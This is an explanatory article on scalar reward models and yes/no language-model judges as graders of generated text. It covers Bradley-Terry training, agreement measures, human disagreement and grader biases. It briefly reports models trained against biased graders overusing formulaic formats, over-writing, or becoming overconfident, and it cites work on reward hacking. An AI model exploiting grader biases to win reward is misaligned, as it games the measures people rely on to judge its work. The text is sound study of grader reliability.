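# Scalar reward models and yes/no language-model judges as graders of generated text

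## What are the two kinds of grader, and how is a grader itself tested?

A grader is a program that scores text from a language model. Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers use a second model as the grader, mostly one of two kinds. A scalar reward model is a language model with a reward head, a final layer that maps the model's internal state to a single number. A yes/no judge is a language model that is asked in ordinary words whether a text meets a stated criterion and replies yes or no.

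Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and a model writes one that sorts the list and returns the middle element. A scalar reward model receives the request and the answer, and returns a number, say 3.2. A yes/no judge receives the request, the answer and a criterion, such as "Does the function sort the list before picking an element?", and returns "yes". For another criterion, "Does the function handle lists of even length?", the correct reply is "no", because the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5 and this function returns 3.

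A reward model's score of 3.2 means little by itself. The model learns from pairwise preferences, which are labels that record which of two answers to the same prompt a person favoured. Training pushes the favoured answer's score above the other's, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Only the gap matters, so 3.2 is a good score beside a rival answer's 1.1 and a poor one beside 5. A judge's "yes" can be read alone, but it covers only the criterion in the question. A reward model has no written criterion. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that the training data determine the criterion, and that the model usually gives no explanation with its score.

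Reward models for text grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early application of RLHF to language. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, extended the method to general user requests. Language-model judges became a research subject of their own in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues) tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human raters of chatbot answers. GPT-4 either compared two answers or scored a single answer out of ten, and asking a judge a yes/no question is a narrower form of the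 same idea.

Both kinds of grader are now used for evaluation, selection and training. For evaluation, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to mark Google's AI-written search summaries on medical questions against 41,180 criteria, with a separate request for each. In selection, a developer generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the top score (best-of-N sampling). In training, the grade becomes the reward that reinforcement learning tries to increase. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its reward in one stage from a public scalar reward model. That stage leaves out instruction-following and agentic prompts because the reward model could not reliably assess complex constraints. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that writes research reports and gets its reward from a judge, which marks each report against a rubric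 (a list of criteria).

### One answer or two, prompted or trained

A judge can grade one answer alone, or compare two and pick the better one. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, while grading answers singly may miss small differences between two good ones. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, whereas grading them singly takes 16 calls. A scalar reward model learns from pairs but scores each answer alone, and sorting the scores ranks any number of answers.

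A grader that compares answers well does not necessarily score them well. *RRC* (2026) reports that reward models that generate text ranked answers much better than scalar models did, but lost most of this lead when they supplied the reward in training. The paper attributes the loss to the models having learned to express a preference between answers, while reinforcement learning needs a usable score for each one.

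Every scalar reward model needs training, because a new reward head produces meaningless numbers. A judge, however, may be either a general-purpose model prompted with a question or a model trained specifically to grade. Step-DeepResearch had a strong model write scores and explanations for reports, trained a dedicated judge on them, and converted the judge's three-way verdicts to binary ones, counting a partly satisfied criterion as not satisfied. An experiment that compares a reward model trained on thousands of human labels with a judge trained on none is therefore comparing training data at least as much as it is comparing graders.

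### Three kinds of label

Testing a grader means checking its output against labels, and what "accuracy" means depends on the kind of label. A preference label records which of two answers someone liked better. A criterion label records a person's verdict on whether one answer meets a stated requirement. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, includes 60,896 such verdicts from physicians. A mechanical label comes from running a program such as a unit test, which runs code on a known input and checks the output. For the median function, a unit test would supply the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and record a failure.

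Mechanical labels remove opinion from the scoring, but opinion still affects the choice of what to check. The median function, for example, passes any set of tests that contains only lists of odd length. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Its code section also avoids labels based on taste, by pairing correct programs with buggy versions, with 164 pairs in each of six programming languages.

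A grader can do well on one kind of label and badly on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences between chatbot answers, and JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 84.1% and 84.8% of the preference labels, but 66.4% and 95.6% of the correctness labels.

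### Measures of agreement

The standard measure for preference labels is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the grader scores the favoured answer higher. Random guessing gets 50%. If both answers get the same score, the grader has not ranked them, and such ties are common when the grader answers only yes or no.

A judge that labels single answers can make two kinds of error. A false rejection is a "no" on a good answer, and a false acceptance is a "yes" on a bad one. If human raters pass 150 of 200 answers, and the judge passes 140 of those 150 and 20 of the other 50, it has made 10 false rejections and 20 false acceptances.

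| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: pass | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| Humans: fail | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge and the humans agree on 170 of 200 answers, or 85%. That sounds good until one notices that a judge which replied "yes" to everything would reach 75%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

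Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own overall pass rate but gave verdicts at random. Here the humans pass 75% and the judge 80%, so they would both say yes 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the time and both say no 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the time, for a chance agreement of 65%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians who judged the same 911 criteria agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.512. Their raw agreement is nine points lower than in the example, but their kappa is only slightly lower because their chance agreement was about 50% rather than 65%.

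The 85% agreement and the kappa of 0.57 don't distinguish between the two kinds of error. The judge rejects 10 of the 150 good answers, a false rejection rate of about 7%, and accepts 20 of the 50 bad ones, a false acceptance rate of 40%. If this judge supplied the reward in training, those 20 bad answers would earn full reward. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that judges with similar overall scores had quite different rates of false acceptance and false rejection, and reinforcement learning would reinforce a judge's bias in either direction.

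*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) emphasises that kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how common bad answers are. If the same judge grades 180 good answers and 20 bad ones with the same error rates as before, agreement rises to 90% while kappa falls to 0.49. The paper proposes averaging the judge's accuracy on good answers (93%) and on bad ones (60%), which gives about 77% for either mix.

A scalar reward model has no built-in pass mark, so error rates do not apply to it until someone chooses one. AUC, which needs no pass mark, is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The example contains 150 × 50 = 7,500 good-bad pairs. The judge orders 4,200 correctly and 200 wrongly, and ties the other 3,100, for an AUC of about 0.77. For bare yes/no verdicts, AUC always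 equals balanced accuracy. None of these measures covers calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the graded event occurs.

### Human disagreement as a ceiling

Every measure above counts the human label as correct, but humans often disagree about the label. The people who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on their choices predicted the same labelers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy, and the preferences of labelers outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy. The models therefore predicted the training labelers' choices about as well as one labeler predicts another's. Because of such disagreement, Lambert and colleagues give 60 to 70% as the accuracy ceiling on several older preference test sets.

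Verdicts on a stated criterion have the same problem. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most often with two physicians per case. When two physicians split, any verdict matches one and contradicts the other. If every case had exactly two physicians, even a grader that knew all the labels in advance would match at most about 89% of them, because it would miss half the labels on the split cases.

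On the same assumption, the physicians agree with each other 77.5% of the time. A grader can score between those two numbers by consistently siding with the common view, even if it knows no more medicine than they do. This is probably how to read results in which a judge "beats" human agreement. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma-4-31B reached 0.698 against HealthBench physicians on macro-F1, a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, while the physicians reached 0.672 against each other. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also warns that a model can pass a comparison with humans simply because the humans were weak annotators.

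Some of the disagreement can be removed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common of three labels instead of a single one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Replacing unusually strict or lenient raters would do little to reduce disagreement in HealthBench, since Borgohain and Mariathas trace only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to which physician gave them. But missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, so any grader will look more accurate on a test set with few borderline answers. For example, in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a judge's binary verdicts matched the winning human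 label 75.5% of the time where only two of five annotators had agreed on it, and 80% where three or four had.

Much of the disagreement between annotators is about whether to call a tie, rather than which answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When both annotators picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. Excluding ties therefore raises the reported agreement. Zheng and colleagues' figures of 85% and 81% exclude ties, and they fall to 66% and 63% when ties are counted.

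The same choice probably explains most of the gap that Norman and colleagues report between a judge's 85% agreement on MT-Bench and its kappa of only about 0.48. The 85% leaves out pairs that humans called ties. If chance agreement is about one third, as they estimate, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 65%, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found with ties included. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but correcting for that alone would bring 85% down only to about 0.78.

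The ceiling also depends on who labels the pairs. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers with screened experts on 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of the pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In the full dataset, two experts disagreed on the same pair half the time. On pairs where swapping the order of the answers did not change the judge's verdict, all three language-model judges in the study agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

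## How does a reward head learn a number from comparisons?

A scalar reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. As the model reads a text, it produces an internal state for each token (a word or part of a word), which is a list of numbers, often several thousand. An output layer normally turns the latest state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, a developer removes that layer and attaches a reward head in its place:

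score = w · h + b

Here h is the internal state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The head multiplies each number in h by its weight, then adds the products and b. In the standard design that Lambert describes, h is the state at the last token of the answer. Each state depends only on the text up to its own token, so only the last one can reflect the whole request and answer.

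The weights in w usually start as random numbers. Training on pairwise preferences adjusts them, and usually the weights of the underlying language model too. For each pair, the model scores the prompt with the chosen answer and, separately, the prompt with the rejected answer.

### From two scores to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a probability:

P(chosen preferred) = e^r_chosen / (e^r_chosen + e^r_rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

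The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r_chosen. Sigmoid is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which amounts to finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model gives the recorded choice a probability of sigmoid(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the person had chosen the other answer, the probability of that choice would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70.

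The derivative of the loss is −(1 − P) with respect to the chosen score and +(1 − P) with respect to the rejected one. Training moves each score against its derivative, so it pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by the same amount. The table gives the size of this push for several score gaps.

| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Push on each score |
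|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 5 produces a gradient on the scores about 120 times smaller than a pair that it misranks by 1.5. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model gets wrong or can barely separate.

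Raters don't have to state how much better an answer is, so the model learns the size of the gap between two answers' scores from how often raters disagree. If 82% of raters favour one answer and 18% the other, the average gradient step on the gap is proportional to 0.82 − sigmoid(gap), which is zero at a gap of about 1.5. In general, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who favour the first answer. If all raters agree, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens. Most real pairs have only a few labels, so the model has to infer p from how people chose between similar answers.

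This only works if the preferences are consistent. For any three answers A, B and C, the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero, so no scores can represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that exact Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the log-odds of the preferences sum to zero around every loop of answers. Training produces scores even when this condition fails, and the paper shows that these scores can reverse the ranking people would give if they considered each answer carefully.

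Developers also have to handle correlations between pairs from the same prompt. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and nine answers give 36 pairs. Lambert explains that scattering these pairs through the training data made the model overfit, so OpenAI put all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses. Most developers also train for only one pass over the data.

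How much the model changes depends on both the push on the scores and the difference between the model's internal states for the two answers. For the weights in the head, the update is the push multiplied by that difference, h_chosen − h_rejected. If the two states are almost the same, the update is tiny even when the model has the order wrong. Two median functions that differ only in how they treat lists of even length could easily produce such a pair. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured this on RewardBench in *When Distance Distracts*. They found the weakest updates in the reasoning category, which includes code, and the paired answers there also had the closest states. Their remedy, NormBT, gives more weight to pairs with close states and improved results on that category by more than 5% in some settings.

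### Why a lone score has no fixed meaning

Adding one constant to every score changes no prediction, as the previous section noted. The loss in fact allows a different constant for every prompt. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two answers to the same prompt,

r′(x, chosen) − r′(x, rejected)
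= [r(x, chosen) + c(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + c(x)]
= r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The loss depends on the scores only through this gap, so r and r′ have the same loss on every pair. They also have the same pairwise accuracy and pick the same winner in best-of-N sampling. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt about medians and subtracting 4 from the score of every answer to a prompt about cooking would not change the loss, because people only compared answers to the same prompt. Changing the scale of the scores does affect the loss. For example, doubling them would turn a gap of 1.5 into 3, and a predicted preference of 82% into 95%.

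Applying the logistic function to a single score gives the predicted probability that the answer would be preferred over one that scores 0. A score of 2.0, for example, gives 0.88. This is not the probability that the answer is good, because nothing in training makes 0 the score of an acceptable answer.

The loss does not determine c(x), but a trained network still computes some value for it, and that value can carry information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested six reward models, three of them trained on pairs, on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled the answers to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The kept answers had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other answers to the same prompt.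 This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The raw scores therefore contained some information about which prompts had the better answers.

That information does not make a cut-off chosen on one dataset work on another. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46 to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2, a related dataset. A developer who wants a cut-off has to fit it separately, using individually labelled answers that resemble the ones the model will grade.

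### Penalties, margins and an added loss

Some variants of the loss constrain the free constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on (r_chosen + r_rejected)² so that several reward models can be combined by taking the median or minimum of their scores, which would be meaningless if each model had its own constants. In the worked example, the penalty pulls the scores from 2.0 and 0.5 towards 0.75 and −0.75, keeping the gap at 1.5. This sets the constant by convention and does not tie it to quality, so a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones would both end up with scores centred on zero. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead pushes the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero, mainly to restrain extreme scores.

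Label smoothing keeps the gap between two scores from growing without limit by treating each label as, for example, 90% rather than 100% reliable. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan et al., 2025) shows that the smoothed loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty proportional to the gap. With 90% reliability, the loss stops pushing the scores apart when the gap reaches log 9, about 2.2. The paper derives the result for a judge that picks between two answers, but the algebra is the same for two scores from a reward head.

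Adding a margin to the loss accounts for how much better raters judged the chosen answer, which a plain preference label discards. If raters gave the chosen answer 5 out of 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin is 3 and the loss becomes −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − 3). When the two rewards differ by 1.5, this raises the loss from about 0.20 to 1.70. Meta used a margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because, according to Lambert, the benefit shrank with scale.

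Another variant keeps the original output layer alongside the reward head and keeps training the model to generate text. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) introduced this approach, called GRM, to stop the shared internal states from fitting the preference data too narrowly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, object that the two goals conflict, which makes training unstable and sensitive to the weight given to each loss.

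These changes seem to help most when preference data are scarce. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared them on two training sets. With Gemma 2 2B and the smaller set, the plain loss averaged 67.5% on RewardBench, compared with 73.9% for a margin, 74.7% for label smoothing and 78.8% for GRM. With the larger set, the plain loss reached 76.4%, slightly ahead of the margin (75.4%) and GRM (75.8%). GRM still improved the older Gemma 2B on the larger set, but by 2.5 points instead of the 3.9 it gained on the smaller one.

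### Ratings, grades and correctness labels

Labels on single answers fix the constant that comparisons leave free, because adding 10 to accurate scores would make each one miss its label by 10. Attribute heads use such labels to learn separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training minimises the squared difference between each score and a human rating. Developers can then see which quality an answer lacks, which they can't tell from a single combined score.

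Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the effect of the constant. The squared error on one prompt's answers has two parts: the error in the differences between answers, and the gap between the model's average score and the average rating. They trained matched models with and without the second part. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without it was slightly more accurate at ranking answers within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). But the model trained with it was better at filtering a dataset. When each model selected the best 30% of answers across all prompts, its choices had human ratings 0.118 points higher.

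Ratings cost more to collect than choices, so attribute heads usually have less data and score less accurately. Zhang and colleagues first tried averaging a preference model with a separately trained attribute model, but this did worse than a plain preference model in best-of-N sampling on unfamiliar prompts. They then trained a preference head and an attribute head on one shared language model by minimizing the sum of the two losses. This did better than all their baselines, and in another test a 7B model trained this way outscored a 70B one.

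An ordinal head predicts a grade. During training, it typically learns both a score for each answer and the cut-points that divide the scale into grades. WildReward-8B uses this method with labels of user satisfaction, and its developers wanted scores that are comparable across prompts. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection test, the answers it selected averaged 3.24, within the range of the other reward models' averages. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats an answer's quality as a probability distribution instead of a single number. The Bradley-Terry model is then the special case in which the difference in quality between two answers follows a logistic distribution centred on the gap between their scores.

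When answers are either right or wrong, an outcome reward model learns from correct/incorrect labels and treats sigmoid(score) as the probability of being correct, typically at every token. A score of 0 therefore means a 50% probability. Lambert warns against confusing this with a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Those pairs may come from unit tests and involve no human preferences, but the Bradley-Terry loss still depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it.

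### A critique or a criterion in the text

A plain reward head scores an answer after the model processes it once. In another variant, the model first writes a critique, and the head computes the score from the model's state at the end of it. A critique of the median function might trace how it handles the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and the score can then reflect the result. Writing the critique makes grading slower, and a different critique can change the score. The head is still trained on comparisons, so the critique doesn't make a single score easier to interpret on its own.

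A developer can also place a criterion in the prompt, such as "prefer the function that handles more inputs correctly". *RewardAnything* (2025) argues for stating such principles in words instead of having the model infer them from chosen and rejected answers, although its own grader generates text and has no reward head. A reward head learns to use the criterion only if the training data include pairs whose winner changes with it. Otherwise the model can fit the data just as well by ignoring the criterion. The free constant may differ between criteria, so a function that scores 3.2 on correctness and 1.1 on readability is not necessarily more correct than it is readable.

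### What a head absorbs besides quality

The loss depends on which answer people chose, not on why they chose it, so the reward head learns to use any feature that predicts the choice. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the longer one scores log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly represent a taste for familiar formats or concise answers. If such a taste favors the worse answer and outweighs the difference in quality, the worse answer gets the higher score. For example, if one answer is better by 0.5 but the other's format adds 0.8 to its score, the other scores 0.3 higher.

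Random labelling errors mostly shrink the gaps between scores, while a habit shared among raters shifts them in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calculates that, for a single pair, a shift in the preference rate from 50% to 55% moves the ideal gap from 0 to 0.20. The paper also cites evidence that more data of the same kind does not reliably prevent a model from amplifying a bias.

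The effect of length on the score is hard to remove because length is partly a sign of quality. A longer answer is more likely to contain what the annotator wanted (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Annotators' choices alone don't show how much of their preference is for content and how much is for length. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves more generally that, without further assumptions, many different mixtures of quality and habit explain the same choices equally well. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) likewise found that standard training struggles to separate what a prompt calls for from length and format, which can make annotators prefer an answer on any prompt.

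A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs may not show what it has learned. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, varying only the random seeds. On the helpfulness task, the largest models were all about 69% accurate. Yet when two of them from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Combining models reduced errors specific to one model, but not errors they shared. Assistants trained against the combined scores still overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers still wrote too much.

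Developers can target a known bias. *reWordBench* (2025) penalises a reward model for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently, and reports that the resulting reward models also led to better outputs. But features that raters like tend to occur together, so suppressing one may increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues penalised length during reinforcement learning. The answers became shorter, but on open-ended questions the model also became overconfident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction and one that merely shifts the bias can look identical in any test on a fixed set of answers, including a test of ranking accuracy.

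## How does a yes/no answer become a score?

A judge replies with a word, but ranking answers requires numbers. Like any language model, a judge computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it outputs one. Suppose a judge reads the median function and the question "Does the function sort the list before picking an element?", and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 and "No" 0.15. The remaining 0.05 is spread over other opening words, such as "The" or "Partly". A developer can compute several different scores from these probabilities.

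### A word, a vote or a probability

The simplest method scores "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 80%, "No" 15%, and unusable tokens the remaining 5%. If the software always picks the most probable token, the score is 1 every time. If it samples, the score is 1 on about 80% of runs and 0 on about 15%, and about 5% of runs produce no usable score.

The developer can also run the judge k times and take the share of "yes" among the usable replies. As k grows, this share approaches 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84. Its standard error is about 0.12 with 10 runs and 0.04 with 100.

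The verdict probability gives the same 0.84 from a single run, without sampling. The log-odds score is log 0.80 − log 0.15, or about 1.67, and the logistic function turns it back into 0.84. The two scores therefore rank answers identically, but log-odds spread out the extremes, so verdict probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 become log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9.

Ranking answers by the probability of "Yes" alone can give a different order. A second answer with 0.78 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "No" would have a lower "Yes" probability than the first answer but a higher verdict probability (0.94).

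Some developers have the judge write a number instead of "Yes" or "No". *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) includes one judge that may output only "Yes" or "No", with the score taken from the verdict's probability, and another that writes a probability between 0 and 1 as text.

The probability of a verdict can be spread across several tokens, such as "yes" and "Yes". Many interfaces also return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, so one of the two verdicts may be missing. When that happens, *ReGround* (2026), which uses "A" and "B" as its verdicts, falls back on the probability of the token the judge output. Some interfaces return no probabilities, so the score has to come from the judge's words or from votes.

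Published formulas need checking too. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes a yes/no judge of search results and gives its score as e^P(yes) / (e^P(yes) + e^P(no)). If P means a probability, this formula can only produce scores between 0.27 and 0.73, and the example above would get 0.66. Qwen's published code for the model computes the ordinary verdict probability.

### Few levels, many ties

A single yes/no verdict allows two possible scores, counting the "yes" votes among k verdicts allows k + 1, and the probability of "yes" can be any value from 0 to 1. If two answers have "yes" probabilities of 0.84 and 0.70, scoring by probability ranks the first higher, but a judge that outputs only the more likely word gives both a "yes", so they tie.

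| Reading | Possible scores | First answer ranks higher | Tie | Second answer ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word | 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One sampled word | 2 | 25% | 64% | 11% |
| Share of 5 votes | 6 | 56% | 26% | 17% |
| Verdict probability or log-odds | continuum | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Ties matter most in best-of-N sampling. If a judge outputs "yes" for 12 of 16 answers, the developer has to pick one of the 12 at random. With continuous scores, the developer can always pick the highest-scoring answer, though a small difference between two scores may be noise.

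Adding levels to a rating scale helps less than one might expect, because judges use only part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time, and compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same rating in 42.5%. A scale of 1 to 10 still left 27.1% tied. Ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and two of the judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. Ratings also varied when a judge rated the same answer ten times, and even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70 to 80% of the time.

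Girrbach and colleagues then tried two scores based on token probabilities. One was the probability of "yes" when they asked the judge whether the answer was good. The other was a weighted rating, which is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives "3" a probability of 0.4 and "4" a probability of 0.6, the weighted rating is 3.6. The table shows average pairwise accuracy over ten test sets, with ties between written ratings broken at random.

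| Judge | Written rating, 1–10 | Probability of "yes" | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 78% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 75% | 80% |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 74% | 82% |

The results in Girrbach and colleagues' table are mixed, although they conclude that both scores consistently match or beat written ratings. Compared with written ratings, the probability of "yes" helped two judges and hurt the other two, while the weighted rating helped three and failed badly on Qwen3 14B. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading, did not follow the yes/no prompt at all, and its "yes" probabilities ranked only 7% of pairs correctly. A developer therefore has to test a scoring method on the judge that will use it.

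The probability of "yes" had a lower average correlation with human and GPT-4 ratings of single answers than written ratings did, at 0.46 to 0.53 for the four judges in the table, compared with 0.53 to 0.63. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the probabilities bunching near 0 and 1. They did not test log-odds, which would spread the values out without changing any ranking.

### The verdict as a linear score

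A judge's log-odds score turns out to have the same form as the output of a reward head. A language model's output layer stores a list of weights u_t for each token t. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for a token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability:

z_t = u_t · h + b_t

Here h is the model's final internal state, as in the previous section, and b_t is a constant that many models leave out. The probability of token t is e^z_t / Z, where Z is the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives log p(t) = z_t − log Z, so

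log p(Yes) − log p(No)
= (z_Yes − log Z) − (z_No − log Z)
= z_Yes − z_No
= (u_Yes − u_No) · h + (b_Yes − b_No)

Z cancels, so the 0.05 probability on other tokens has no effect. With w = u_Yes − u_No and b = b_Yes − b_No, the score is w · h + b. This is the formula for a reward head, so a judge read at its first token is also a linear scorer.

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, already uses this equivalence. When it loads the Qwen judge, it subtracts the "no" weights from the "yes" weights and uses the result as a head with a single output. Without this step, according to vLLM's example *Qwen3 Reranker*, the judge would compute 151,669 logits, one for each token, and use only two of them. In Qwen's own example, the resulting scores for the question "What is the capital of China?" are 7.625 for a passage that names Beijing and −11.375 for a passage about gravity.

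The identity has limits:

- Adding up the probabilities of "yes" and "Yes", as Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision*, do, makes the score the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is not linear in h. The departure is small, because two tokens together add at most log 2, or 0.69, to the logit of the larger one.
- A model that caps its logits with a nonlinear function also breaks it. Sampling temperature only rescales the score.
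- If the judge writes an analysis first, the score is linear in the state at the end of the analysis, which depends on what the judge happened to write. An average of verdict probabilities over several analyses is not linear in any one state.

"Linear" describes only the last step, since h is itself a very complicated function of the text.

### What still separates a judge from a reward head

A scalar reward model and a yes/no judge differ first in their starting direction. A new reward head begins with random weights, whereas a judge's u_Yes − u_No already separates contexts where "yes" comes next from contexts where "no" does, because the model learned this from ordinary text. A judge can therefore work without any grading labels.

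The "yes" direction is not necessarily the best one for grading. Girrbach and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a judge's internal state without changing its weights. A linear probe is essentially a reward head on a frozen language model. With Qwen3 14B, probes scored 89 to 90% on JudgeBench, where labels record correctness, while the probability of "yes" scored 69%. On RewardBench, the probes scored only 74 to 76%, compared with 87% for "yes". A probe can evidently find information that the "yes" direction misses, but what it finds also depends on the pairs used to train it.

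The training labels usually differ too. Yes/no labels fix the score's zero point, which comparisons don't determine. This difference comes from the training data, not the architecture, since a developer can also fit a judge's log-odds score to pairs. Tevatron, a toolkit for search models, offers both forms in one release. Some of its models compute the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and others use a single new output.

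A judge's criterion is part of its prompt, so a developer can reword it without retraining. Changing "Does the function sort the list?" to "Does the function handle lists of even length?" changes the hidden state h but not the weights w that turn it into a score. The wording therefore affects accuracy. Qwen reports that its search judge scores about 1 to 5% lower in most retrieval tests when the prompt omits the task instruction.

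A judge that has not been trained to rank answers may give verdict probabilities that are not comparable from one answer to the next. Liu, Zhang and Xiao tested this on image search. A first-stage search model supplied 16 candidates per query, and the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B either answered a yes/no question about each candidate or chose among all 16 at once. The search model alone ranked a correct candidate first for 74.9% of queries. Choosing among all 16 raised this to 76.8%, while the yes/no questions lowered it to 69.5%.

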